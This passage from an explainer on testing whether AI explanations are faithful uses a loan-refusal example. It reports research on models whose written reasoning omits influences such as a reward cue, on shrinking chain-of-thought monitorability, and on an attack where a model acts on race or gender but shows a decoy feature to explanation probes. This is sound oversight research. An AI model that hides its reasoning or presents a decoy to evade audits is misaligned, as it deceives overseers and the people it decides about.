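*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that these tests count incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. A hint might lead the model to write steps that then produce the answer. Those steps would be a true part of how the model reached the answer, even though they leave out the hint. Miller found that people's explanations are also selective.

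The objection is right about what "unfaithful" should mean, but it does little to help the loan applicant. If the manager's remark turned an approval into a refusal, an explanation that mentions only the late payment omits the one thing the applicant would contest. The hint test measures only whether explanations disclose such influences. Finding out whether the stated reasons also affected the output requires changing the facts they cite, such as the late payment.

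### Asking what would have changed the answer

The officer could also ask the chatbot what would have had to be different for it to recommend approval. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can answer such questions about themselves. The researchers gave seven models three simple prediction tasks. One was to judge from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000, and the other two concerned house prices and heart disease.

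Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible inputs, so the researchers could query each model on all of them and learn exactly which changes would reverse each prediction and which of those changes was smallest. They asked the model for a counterfactual explanation and checked it in a new conversation, where the original prediction could not influence the result.

When language models were asked simply for a change that would reverse the prediction, nearly every suggestion worked, but most were much larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3, for example, always found a change that worked. But when asked to alter a house so that its predicted price would exceed $1.5 million, it gave the largest house in the data 46% of the time, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. Such an answer doesn't show how much of a change would have been enough.

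The researchers then asked the models for the smallest change that would reverse the prediction. On the income task, the share of suggestions that reversed it fell from 97% to 36%, because the models were now changing too little. Across all tasks, the models found the exact smallest change 15% of the time, up from 3%.

Unstable predictions do not explain these failures. Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question in 50 ways for one model, and 91% of the failed suggestions failed under every wording. Neither stronger models nor models that reasoned at length before answering were clearly better at the task. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

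The officer can test the suggestion like any other counterfactual explanation, by making the suggested change and running the model again. Since a chatbot's answers can vary, the officer should do this several times. If the answers change as predicted, the suggestion is a correct counterfactual explanation, even though it came from the model. The officer can then undo parts of the change to see whether a smaller one would also work.

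### Reasoning that models no longer write down

Written reasoning is most informative when a model cannot solve the problem without it. A person who needs paper to multiply two long numbers leaves a record of the steps, but someone who can do it mentally may write down only the result, or a tidy version of the method. Several studies from 2026 suggest that language models are becoming more able to solve problems without writing out the steps.

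*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) examined how different stages of training affect what people can learn from a model's written reasoning. It measured this indirectly, by testing how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning and how well it can control what its written reasoning contains.

Models with lower perplexity were better at reasoning without writing it down. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, and developers try to reduce it when they first train a model. Some changes to the model's architecture also improved unwritten reasoning. Later training with rewards, and training on text from other models, could increase a model's control over what its written reasoning contains. Wang and colleagues describe their measures of unwritten reasoning and of this control as imperfect,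 but conclude that written reasoning will become less useful for oversight as models become more capable. draganover (2026) gathers further evidence for the link with perplexity in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* and urges all the leading laboratories to publish their own figures.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, reports a similar change in current models. He writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

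Written reasoning is still useful for monitoring. *Monitoring Monitorability*, presented at a 2026 conference, found that misbehaviour is easier to detect from a model's reasoning than from its actions alone, and that longer reasoning is usually more informative. Anthropic's finding that reasoning was longer when it omitted a hint is compatible with this, because longer reasoning gives a reader more information on average but can still leave out a particular influence. A disclosure rate measured on one model may not apply to its successor, so anyone who relies on written reasoning needs to repeat the test after each update.

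### Reading the model's internal activity

Each layer of a language model turns every token the model processes into a long list of numbers, called activations. Someone with access to these numbers can look for influences on the output that the output doesn't show.

An attribution graph traces how they led to a particular word:

1. Run the prompt and record the activations.
2. Use a separately trained network to break them down into features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable concept. These features are internal to the model, unlike the inputs that the word "feature" has meant so far.
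3. Use gradients to estimate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the chosen word.
4. Remove the weak connections, then label and group the features that remain.
5. Suppress or replace an important feature and check that the output changes as the graph predicts.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one path estimated the rough size of the answer while another computed its last digit, and the two combined to give 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1, which was not the procedure in the graph. The graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

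A more recent tool produces text directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model to work as a pair. The first receives the activations for one token and describes them in words. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activations. Training reduces the average error

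‖h − AR(z)‖²

where h is the original list of activations, z is the description and AR(z) is the reconstruction. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, a shorter account for general readers, explains the need for the second copy. Nobody knows in advance what an activation represents, so there is no correct description against which to check the first copy's work.

The finished pairs explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. At 70%, for example, the squared error is 30% of what it would be if the second copy always output the average activations. So the descriptions contain information about the activations, but individual statements in them can still be false.

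Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method to investigate a strange answer from Claude Opus 4.6. A user had asked it to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this, because a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model processed the question and later outweighed one for numbers ending in 92.

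The researchers also ran what was effectively a hint test, asking Opus 4.6 for a random odd number while a line elsewhere in the prompt showed that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number with that line and always gave an odd one without it. The descriptions mentioned the reward, although the output never did. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, converted the difference back into activations and added it to the model's own, which made odd numbers much more common. This is stronger evidence than a plausible description alone, because the edit changed the answer in the expected direction.

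Such edits don't always work. In another experiment, the descriptions suggested that the model was planning to end a rhyme with "rabbit". Replacing the rabbit with a mouse changed the rhyme as intended only about half the time.

The descriptions also contain many false claims about the text the model was processing. In one case, a passage about Korean historical records was described as referring to a particular source, which the passage never named. Broad themes were right more often than names and quotations, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Readers can check claims about the text against the text itself, but they can't check claims about the model's reasoning this way, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat the descriptions as hypotheses and test them with other methods.

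Other tools let people ask specific questions. *LatentQA* trains a model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. This helps people who already have a suspicion, but a question can suggest its own answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained similar tools, rewording the questions shifted the scores by around 10%, and some of the answers were made up but stated confidently. The Jacobian lens lists the concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers instead of describing them in prose. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report preliminary evidence that an improved version more reliably finds the intermediate results a model uses.

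Lindsey's update describes how such tools have changed his team's priorities. For years the team mainly tried to understand the mechanisms of neural networks completely. It now concentrates on work that could improve safety within 18 months, including monitoring activations for reasoning that doesn't appear in the text. The team doesn't yet think that tools for turning activations into text are reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

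### What to conclude from a fluent explanation

The loan officer can check the chatbot's claim that the late payment decided the recommendation by confirming that the file contains a late payment, then changing that entry and asking again. If the recommendation stays the same, the late payment did not decide it alone. Until somebody has done this, a lender that copies the chatbot's reason into a refusal notice has no evidence that the notice is accurate.

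It is harder to draw conclusions from what an explanation leaves out. Suppose the officer thinks there is a 50% chance that the manager's remark affected the recommendation. If the chatbot discloses 40% of such influences and never reports a false one, an explanation that omits the remark lowers that chance only to 37.5%. At Claude 3.7 Sonnet's disclosure rate of 25%, it would fall to 43%. Asking for a longer or more confident explanation wouldn't change this calculation unless it also raised the disclosure rate.

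| Question | Where to start | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Did this fact affect the recommendation? | Change the fact and ask again several times | The ability to query the model |
| Which passage in a long file led to this statement? | ContextCite or a similar method | The probability of a given text |
| Is this statement correct? | Look for a source that supports it | The source |
| What would have changed the recommendation? | Ask the model, then test its suggestion in a new conversation | The ability to query the model |
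| What steps might have led to the answer? | Read the full written reasoning, then change the facts it relies on | The full reasoning, not just a summary |
| Did something influence the answer that appears nowhere in the text? | Activation descriptions, followed by an attribution graph or an edit | The model's internals and a specialist |

An affected person can rarely do any of this, because they can't query the lender's chatbot or see the prompt. The lender should keep the full prompt, including the officer's remarks, and record the model version. Without those records, nobody can later test whether the stated reason was the real one.

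## Checking that an explanation is true to the model

Changing a fact and running the model again tests one stated reason. Testing a whole explanation takes four steps:

1. State what the explanation claims about the model. "Delinquency and inquiries were the main reasons" could mean that the score would be much lower without these two facts, or that they would produce a high score by themselves.
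2. Choose altered inputs that bear on the claim, such as the applicant's file without the two facts.
3. Run the model on the altered inputs and measure how well its scores agree with the claim.
4. Repeat the measurement for random explanations, such as two facts drawn by lot.

The last step is to compare the result with the effect of removing facts at random. Removing delinquency and inquiries lowers the refused applicant's score by 5.5 of its 9.5 points, which is less than the average drop of 6.1 points from removing two random facts.

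### Three measures of one refusal

*ERASER* (2019), a set of language tasks for testing explanations, introduced two measures for explanations that name a set of features R:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

Here s is the model's score for the output being explained. Comprehensiveness is how much s falls when the named features are removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency is how much s falls when only the named features are kept, so lower is better. For the loan, removing a fact means setting it to the value for the reference applicant, who has none of the four.

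| Facts named | Comprehensiveness | Score with only these facts | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and delinquency | 7 | 3 | 6.5 |
| Delinquency and inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4 |
| History and utilisation | 4 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Average of all six pairs | 6.1 | 3.4 | 6.1 |

History and delinquency are the better explanation by comprehensiveness. Removing the short history also cancels the effect of high utilisation, so the pair is credited with all 4 points that short history and high utilisation add together. Delinquency and inquiries are better by sufficiency, because a short history adds nothing once utilisation is removed. Each pair scores better than a random pair on one measure and worse on the other, so a lender that reports only one measure can make either pair look good.

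Measuring the decision instead of the score does not help here, because all six pairs of facts tie. Removing any pair gets the loan approved, and no pair is enough on its own for refusal.

The third measure, infidelity, applies to attributions. It comes from *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), and low values are good:

infidelity = E[(φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²]

I is a change to the input, φ is the list of attributions, and E is the average over the changes the tester chooses. For the loan, I has a 1 for each fact removed. The attributions of those facts add up to a predicted fall in the score. Infidelity is the average squared gap between the predicted fall and the real one.

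The table compares the Shapley values with the points the applicant would lose if each fact were removed on its own. It also gives the average result of the same comparison when the Shapley values are shuffled among the four facts.

| Attribution (history, utilisation, delinquency, inquiries) | Infidelity, removing one fact | Infidelity, removing any combination |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values: 2, 2, 3, 2.5 | 2 | 2 |
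| The same numbers, shuffled | 1.59 | 2.34 |
| Loss from removing each fact alone: 4, 4, 3, 2.5 | 0 | 4 |
| The same numbers, shuffled | 0.84 | 3.59 |

If the tester removes one fact at a time, the Shapley values score worse than a random shuffle of the same values. If all 16 combinations are equally likely, they score better than the shuffle, and the other attribution scores worse than its own shuffle. The model and the explanations are the same in both columns. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* shows that many existing methods each minimise infidelity for some choice of changes, so whoever picks the changes has considerable influence over which method scores best.

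### Where the measures part ways

Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can all conflict at once. They build a model with four yes/no features that gives one input a score of 20, then compare three attributions for that score. The first has the best infidelity, 0 compared with 25.5 and 28 for the others. The second has the best sufficiency, 13 compared with 19 and 14. The third has the best comprehensiveness, 19 compared with 14 and 15. Adding a feature never lowers this model's score, so the conflict doesn't depend on the model behaving strangely.

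They then rewrite eight published measures in a common form, which shows three places where measures can differ:

- What the explanation claims. An attribution might predict how far the score will move, name features the score depends on, or name features that are enough to support it.
- Which comparisons count. A tester might remove one set of features or many, and replace them with a reference, a blur or random noise.
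- How to combine the results. Most of the eight take an average, but one takes a correlation.

The last choice can matter as much as the others. For example, multiplying the loan's Shapley values by ten gives 20, 20, 30 and 25. This doesn't change the correlation between predicted and actual falls, but it makes infidelity much larger.

Shanklin and colleagues consider three reasons why measures might disagree. People might have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, they might measure the same thing with different errors, or they might share a general idea that leaves the details open. The researchers favour the third reason. A list of two facts could mean "the score depends on these" or "these were enough", so nobody can check its accuracy until someone decides which is meant. The loan example at least counts against measurement error, because the measures conflict even though all its numbers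 are exact.

### Letting the context decide

Where the general idea leaves details open, Shanklin and colleagues fill them in by considering the explanation's form and subject, the rules that govern it and the purpose it serves. All three support their recommendation that Regulation B notices use a reference point near the approval line.

We can try this on the conflict above. The reference is the just-approved applicant with a long history and low utilisation, who has the same delinquency and inquiries.

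| Facts named | Comprehensiveness | Score with only these facts taken from the refused applicant |
|---|---|---|
| History and utilisation | 4 | 9.5 |
| History and delinquency | 4 | 5.5 |
| Delinquency and inquiries | 0 | 5.5 |

The conflict disappears without anyone having to choose between the measures, because no pair beats history and utilisation on either one. If the reference has a short history and low utilisation, the measures agree again, this time on any pair that includes utilisation. Context therefore settles a lot here, but the lender must still choose which just-approved reference to use.

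Shanklin and colleagues leave open how to treat joint effects in a notice, and they postpone the questions of what should count as a favourable result and how to combine results. They work through only one setting, which has detailed rules and a documented purpose. Their approach settles less in other settings, such as when a developer is looking for a bug. The developer has no such rules or documented purpose, and may need to report several measures.

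The Wells Fargo procedure names the factors with the largest Shapley values. This is equivalent to maximising a particular measure of faithfulness, the correlation between falls in the score and the share of named factors removed. The equivalence helps show what the procedure assumes, but the measure would be worthless as a test, because the procedure's own notice would always get top marks. Whoever runs a test should therefore choose a measure that fits the claim being tested, and choose it before seeing which explanation does best on it.

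### Unrealistic inputs, and retraining without the named features

Every altered loan file in these examples could belong to a real person, but a photograph with half its pixels painted grey is unlike anything an image model saw in training. The model's score may fall because the picture is strange rather than because important information is missing.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured the size of this problem in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their model classified 76.68% of ordinary test photographs correctly, but only 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. A new model, trained from scratch on photographs damaged in the same way, classified 63.53% correctly, so most of the information was still there but the first model couldn't use it.

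They built a test called ROAR (remove and retrain) on this finding:

1. Use an explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked share, such as 10% or 50%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new model on the altered images, five times over to even out chance.
4. Compare its accuracy with the accuracy after removing random pixels. The better the method, the more accuracy should fall.

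Three methods did worse than random removal on three sets of photographs: plain gradients, integrated gradients, and guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the way back through the network. SmoothGrad-Squared, which combines the squares of 15 noisy estimates, and VarGrad, which uses their variance, did far better than random removal.

Retraining also matters when the informative features are already known. Hooker and colleagues made data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the outcome, and tested the worst possible ranking, which put those four last. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it held steady until the test removed the informative features.

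ROAR examines a different model from the one being explained. In the loan example where debt collectors write to everyone with a delinquency and nobody else, a retrained model could use the letter in place of the delinquency and lose no accuracy. ROAR would then make delinquency look unimportant, although the original formula gives it 3 points. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features cause this problem and suggest removing features in stages, so that accuracy drops sharply once the last copy is removed.

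Song, Cha and Seo (2023) make a more serious criticism in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. They blurred the explanations before running the ROAR test. Blurring uses only the explanation, so it cannot add information about the model. Yet one kind of blur improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another did so in 74. A variant of ROAR designed to reduce bias had the same weakness.

The reason seems to be the shape of the removed area. On photographs of birds, removing 90% of the pixels at random left a retrained model with 62% accuracy, while removing a single random rectangle of the same size left it with 5%. This is probably because a rectangle can remove the whole bird, whose outline stays visible when the missing pixels are scattered. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two best methods also tended to remove whole objects, so part of those methods' success may come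 from the shape of what they remove.

Song and colleagues also prove that an explanation containing no information about the model can get a better ROAR result than one that reveals exactly which feature the explanation method picked. If the outcome depends only on the first of two features, an explanation that always names the first feature gets the best result, whatever the model uses. A good ROAR result is therefore evidence that the named features carried information about the outcome, but showing that this model relied on them requires further evidence.

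### Randomising the model

Other checks keep the input the same and deliberately damage the model. If a lender replaced the points in its formula with random numbers, a faithful explanation of the refusal should change. A letter template that cites a late payment whenever the file contains one would produce the same explanation, so it would fail the check.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues ran two such tests on methods that highlight pixels. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the highlights before and after. In the second, they trained one network on images with shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise them, and compared its highlights with those for a network trained on the true labels.

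Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but guided backpropagation failed. Its highlights barely changed when the weights became random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines shapes without using the model. People may well find such a picture convincing because it traces the bird they expect to see.

Whether a method passes can depend on how the tester measures similarity. Viewers could still make out the bird in integrated gradients maps after several blocks of the network were randomised, but the pattern of positive and negative values was unrelated to the original. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tested an image model's built-in explanation. After full randomisation, the maps still had a similarity of 0.963 by one common measure, where 1 means identical, but the top tenth of image patches overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would give.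 In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), one method's maps kept a rank correlation of about 1.00 after the last three layers were randomised, while another similarity measure fell to around 0.5.

Two replies question what failing the test shows. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an image of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a random network may respond to it too, and similar highlights for the trained and random networks could both be right. They designed tasks in which a trained network had to ignore part of the picture. In one, each picture paired two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation now passed, because it highlighted the object that determined the label for the trained network and both objects for the untrained one. Their evidence is mostly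 example pictures, but it shows that the choice of task may have caused some of the original failures.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue that an accurate explanation should sometimes stay similar after part of a model is randomised. If only the upper layers are randomised, the lower ones still respond to a face or a fish but not to the flat surface of a lake, so the lake remains irrelevant. They also prove that pure noise gets nearly the best possible result under a common similarity measure, because two random pictures don't resemble each other. In their experiments, guided backpropagation did poorly when they randomised the model but clearly beat several gradient methods when they covered up parts of the image.

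Sarpong and Commey call the randomisation checks necessary but not sufficient. The checks are certainly not sufficient, because a method that picked two reasons at random would give different ones on each run and pass. Passing shows only that a method's output varies when the model does. The checks are necessary if the test changes the whole model and the task leads the original and changed models to use different features of the input, in which case a method that fails is not explaining the model.

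### Telling apart models that predict equally well

Two lenders' models may make nearly the same decisions even though only one of them uses gender. Researchers call a group of models that perform about equally well a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. An auditor would want explanations that show which model uses gender.

In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) tested whether measures of faithfulness can detect deception. They used an existing attack on LIME and SHAP, both of which query the model on unrealistic inputs. The attacker's model uses only race or gender to make decisions about real people. It switches to a harmless decoy feature when an input looks artificial, so the explanation attributes the model's decisions to the decoy.

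The researchers wrote explanations that named either the protected feature or a decoy as the most important, and checked whether each measure scored the true explanation higher. They did this for ten manipulated models, trained on one credit dataset and two criminal justice datasets.

| Measure | How it works | Failures in 10 cases |
|---|---|---|
| PGI | Disturb the named features; the output should change a lot | 3 |
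| PGU | Disturb the other features; the output should hardly change | 7 |
| AXE | Predict the output from the named features, using only real cases | 0 |

PGI and PGU fail for the same reason as LIME and SHAP. They query the model on altered inputs, where the attacker controls its output. AXE, designed by Rawal and colleagues, finds the real people who most resemble the applicant on the features the explanation names, and checks whether the model's decisions about them match its decision about the applicant. For one of the credit models, AXE scored the true explanation 1.00 and the decoy 0.68, while PGI scored them 0.03 and 0.15.

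AXE also gives a sensible answer for the loan if all 16 kinds of applicant are equally common. The lender then refuses three in four applicants with a short history and high utilisation, so these facts predict the refusal. It refuses only one in four of those with a delinquency and many inquiries. But if just one applicant in ten had a delinquency and one in ten had many inquiries, independently of each other, the lender would refuse only 19% of applicants with a short history and high utilisation, and those two facts would predict approval.

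The perfect result therefore needs some caution. Each manipulated model used a single feature for real people, which is the easiest case for AXE. AXE also uses only real cases, so it can't separate features that always occur together. It would give the collector's letter the same mark as the delinquency, even though only the delinquency is in the formula. A good mark shows that the named features predict the model's output among real people. To find out which of two matching features the model uses, you have to test an artificial file that contains one without the other, or inspect the formula.

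### Data with a known answer

If researchers build the data themselves, they know which features matter and can check an explanation against them. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) want such tests to be standard. They describe several, including some that use brain scans with artificial lesions or texts written to be balanced by gender. They argue more broadly that the field has been evaluating its methods without first defining what a correct explanation is.

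Their main evidence concerns suppressor variables, features that say nothing about the outcome but help the model clean up another feature. Suppose that a person's usual card balance predicts default and that their holiday spending does not. The lender knows only the January balance, which is the sum of the two, and the holiday spending. The best model subtracts one from the other:

usual balance = January balance − holiday spending

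Holiday spending now has as much weight in the formula as the January balance. An attribution will list it, and a removal test will confirm the attribution, because predictions get worse without it. Yet on its own, holiday spending doesn't help the lender predict whether someone will default. Spending 500 more over the holidays wouldn't change the score, since both figures would rise by 500.

Haufe and colleagues give a second example with random noise. One feature equals the outcome, coded as 1 or −1, plus noise, and the other contains only noise that is correlated with the first feature's. The best linear model weights them in the ratio

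w₂ / w₁ = −c × s₁ / s₂

where c is the correlation between the two noises and s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations. With the variances they use in an illustration, 0.8 and 0.5, a correlation of 0.8 makes the ratio −1.01. The feature that says nothing about the outcome gets slightly more weight than the one that does.

Haufe and colleagues propose a minimum requirement, the statistical association property, which requires any feature that a method marks as important to be statistically associated with the outcome. LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations all violate it. So do simple linear models when people read their weights as importance, so choosing a transparent model doesn't avoid the problem. They recommend first working out what users need to know and defining the problem formally, then designing a method and testing it by theory and on data with known answers.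 They consider existing guidance too abstract for this purpose, including explainability fact sheets like the one Sokol and Flach proposed.

One reply is that the attribution in the holiday example is true, since the model does use holiday spending. Haufe and colleagues accept that most methods aim to find the features a model uses, but they object to what people conclude from the results. An auditor who finds that a hiring model gives weight to gender may conclude that it discriminates, when the model might be using gender to remove gender's influence from another feature. This warning is fair, but it concerns the relation between the model and the world, so it does not make the attribution unfaithful to the model.

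A second reply concerns features that matter only together. *cc-Shapley* (2026) accepts that suppressors are a problem but stresses that interactions can create information that no single feature carries. Suppose people default when exactly one of two facts is true of them, and each fact is true of half the population, independently of the other. Together the two facts determine who defaults, but neither alone is associated with default, so the association property would rule out naming either. The property is too strict for such cases when applied to single features.

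Rawal and colleagues also object to some answer keys because several measures check only whether an explanation puts the features in the right order with the right signs. A model with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 then has the same key as one with weights of 0.5 and 0.3, although the first feature counts for more in the first model.

Tests with known answers are also limited by the data they use. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) notes that many benchmarks avoid realistic correlations between the features that matter and those that don't, such as an object and its background. These benchmarks therefore leave out suppressors, which cause popular methods to fail. Haufe and colleagues agree that such benchmarks can never cover every real setting, and value them mainly for exposing failures. Failing on simple data with a known answer shows that a method is faulty, but passing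 justifies trust in it only for data built in the same way.

An explanation that scores higher for correctness may not be more useful in practice. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 people explanations that were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct when measured against a known answer. Not every drop in correctness made people worse at predicting the output, and only some people did much better than chance even with fully correct explanations.

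## Checking that an explanation stays the same when it should

An explanation is stable if it stays the same when nothing relevant has changed. Even an explanation that is true to the model can change when someone computes it again. If the lender's software cites delinquency on Monday and card utilisation on Tuesday, for the same file and model, the applicant doesn't know which entry to check. Four things can make an explanation change, and each needs its own check.

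| What varies | Check | What a change in the explanation suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling inside the method | Explain the same file several times | The sample is too small, or the features are too close to rank |
| Tiny differences in the input | Alter a number by an amount that shouldn't matter | A fault in the method, unless the model itself reacts to the difference |
| The explanation method | Run another method on the same model and file | Usually, that the methods answer different questions |
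| The model | Explain the same file with other, equally accurate models | The reasons depend on which model the lender happened to choose |

### Measuring agreement

Most readers look only at the first few reasons, so the simplest measure is top-k overlap, the share of the k leading features that two explanations have in common. Spearman's rank correlation compares the whole order. It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite ones and close to 0 for unrelated ones. For n features without ties, the formula is

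ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / [n(n² − 1)]

where d is the difference between a feature's two ranks. Tied features share the average of their ranks, and ρ is then the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks.

| Explanation of the loan score | History | Utilisation | Delinquency | Inquiries | Two leading reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | Delinquency, inquiries |
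| Surrogate with a narrow neighbourhood | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3 | 2.5 | History, utilisation |

The top-2 overlap is zero and the rank correlation is −0.78. The top-3 overlap is two thirds, but this isn't evidence of agreement, because any two lists of three facts chosen from the same four share at least two.

### Repeated runs and tiny changes

SHAP usually fills in missing features from a random sample of other people, so a new sample can produce different SHAP values. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a loan applicant whom a neural network confidently classed as a bad risk. One run of SHAP ranked credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest, while another run on the same model and applicant ranked savings, checking account and credit history highest.

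The researchers explained each prediction five times, using different samples of 100 people, a size that SHAP tutorials commonly use. On two small datasets, the neural network's usual leading feature came first in about 96% of runs. On a set of 45,000 loan records, it came first in only 70%, and two runs had different leading features 43% of the time. The researchers could not control every random choice inside the software, so the samples may not account for all of the variation.

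The attributions themselves had hardly changed. Almost no pair of runs differed by more than the researchers' reference level for random variation, measured by the straight-line distance between their lists of attributions. But when several features have nearly equal attributions, a small change is enough to reorder them. This reordering also happened for predictions the model was very confident about.

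The loan example shows how to judge whether the order of the facts in an explanation would change on a rerun. At the lender with many young customers, SHAP gives delinquency 2.7 points and inquiries 2.25. If the software estimates these values from 100 applicants drawn at random, each typically varies by less than 0.1, so the order almost never changes. With a sample of ten, inquiries would rank above delinquency in about one run in eight, assuming the two facts are independent. Rerunning is practical for a single refusal. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain 9,000 predictions once, or roughly ten seconds each.

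A lender could fix the software's random seed so that every run gives the same result, but that result would still be one draw among many. It could also replace the random sample with a few averaged cases. Hwang and colleagues found that this made runs agree much more closely but moved the results away from those for the full training data. For a decision tree, the three leading features differed from the full-data ones by more than the reference level in 89% of comparisons, against 6% with ordinary random samples. The explanation becomes more stable, but it is based on a slightly different reference.

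To test for tiny changes, the tester might raise an applicant's income by 20 and explain the altered file with the same random seed. LIME could fail this check if the income rose from 29,990 to 30,010 and crossed into another of LIME's ranges, even though the model treated both incomes alike. But explanations should differ when a small change affects the score. If the lender counts utilisation above 80% as high, an applicant with a short history scores 4 points more at 81% than a similar applicant does at 79%. The tester should therefore first check whether the model's score has changed.

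### When two methods disagree about one model

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named the problem of explanation methods disagreeing with each other. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at three companies. 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought numbers from different methods were not comparable, so they compared the top features, their order and their signs instead.

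The researchers then ran six methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients, on four datasets. For a neural network that predicted risk scores for criminal defendants from seven features, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked the same image patches, and their correlation was 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, ranked single pixels, and their correlation was 0.001.

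In a second study, 25 people, 12 of whom had also been interviewed, saw pairs of explanations that the researchers had picked because they disagreed strongly. Participants who noticed a conflict said which explanation they would rely on and why. About a third of the reasons concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition. Fourteen participants had met such conflicts in their own work. Seven followed personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to decide, and two used a measure of faithfulness.

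Intuition is a poor way to judge explanations because people favor the ones that sound plausible. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) likewise reports that educators trusted the explanations that matched what they already believed about why students pass or fail.

Sarpong and Commey argue that much reported disagreement is no surprise, because the methods compute different quantities. They propose four steps:

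1. Check that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same features.
2. Compare their reference inputs and how they fill in missing features.
3. Measure each method's sampling error against a much longer run.
4. Report a real disagreement only if everything so far matches.

The two methods weight the altered files differently, so the conflict over the loan ends at step 2. The lender should go back to the applicant's question instead of choosing the answer that most methods give.

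A vote among methods could mislead anyway, because methods can agree and be wrong together. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, notes this risk, though it treats strong disagreement as a warning sign. On the loan score, for instance, LIME with its widest neighbourhood agrees exactly with Shapley values, yet both rank the two facts that matter least to the decision as the most important. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. That may make a model easier to explain, but agreement produced by training is poor evidence that the explanations are right.

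*GRANITE* (2026) attributes disagreement between methods to how they fill in missing features and to features that act jointly, and looks for groups of inputs within which the methods agree. Among applicants with high utilisation, the loan formula becomes 4h + 3d + 2.5i, which has no joint term. If the reference also has high utilisation, Shapley values and surrogates of any width all give 4, 3 and 2.5. However, utilisation no longer appears in the explanation, so the lender would have to add that the numbers hold only among applicants with high utilisation.

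### When two equally accurate models disagree

Suppose a second lender's scorecard adds 3 points each for a short history and high utilisation, and 1 point each for a delinquency and many inquiries. It also refuses anyone with more than 6 points. The two lenders make the same decision for all 16 kinds of applicant. But the second lender's Shapley values are 3, 3, 1 and 1, so it would name history and utilisation where the first names delinquency and inquiries.

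Each notice accurately reflects the model behind it, so the notices should differ, and a method that gave both scores the same attribution would be wrong. If the lenders explained the decision instead of the score, both would get shares of 5/12, 5/12, 1/12 and 1/12, because those shares depend only on who is refused.

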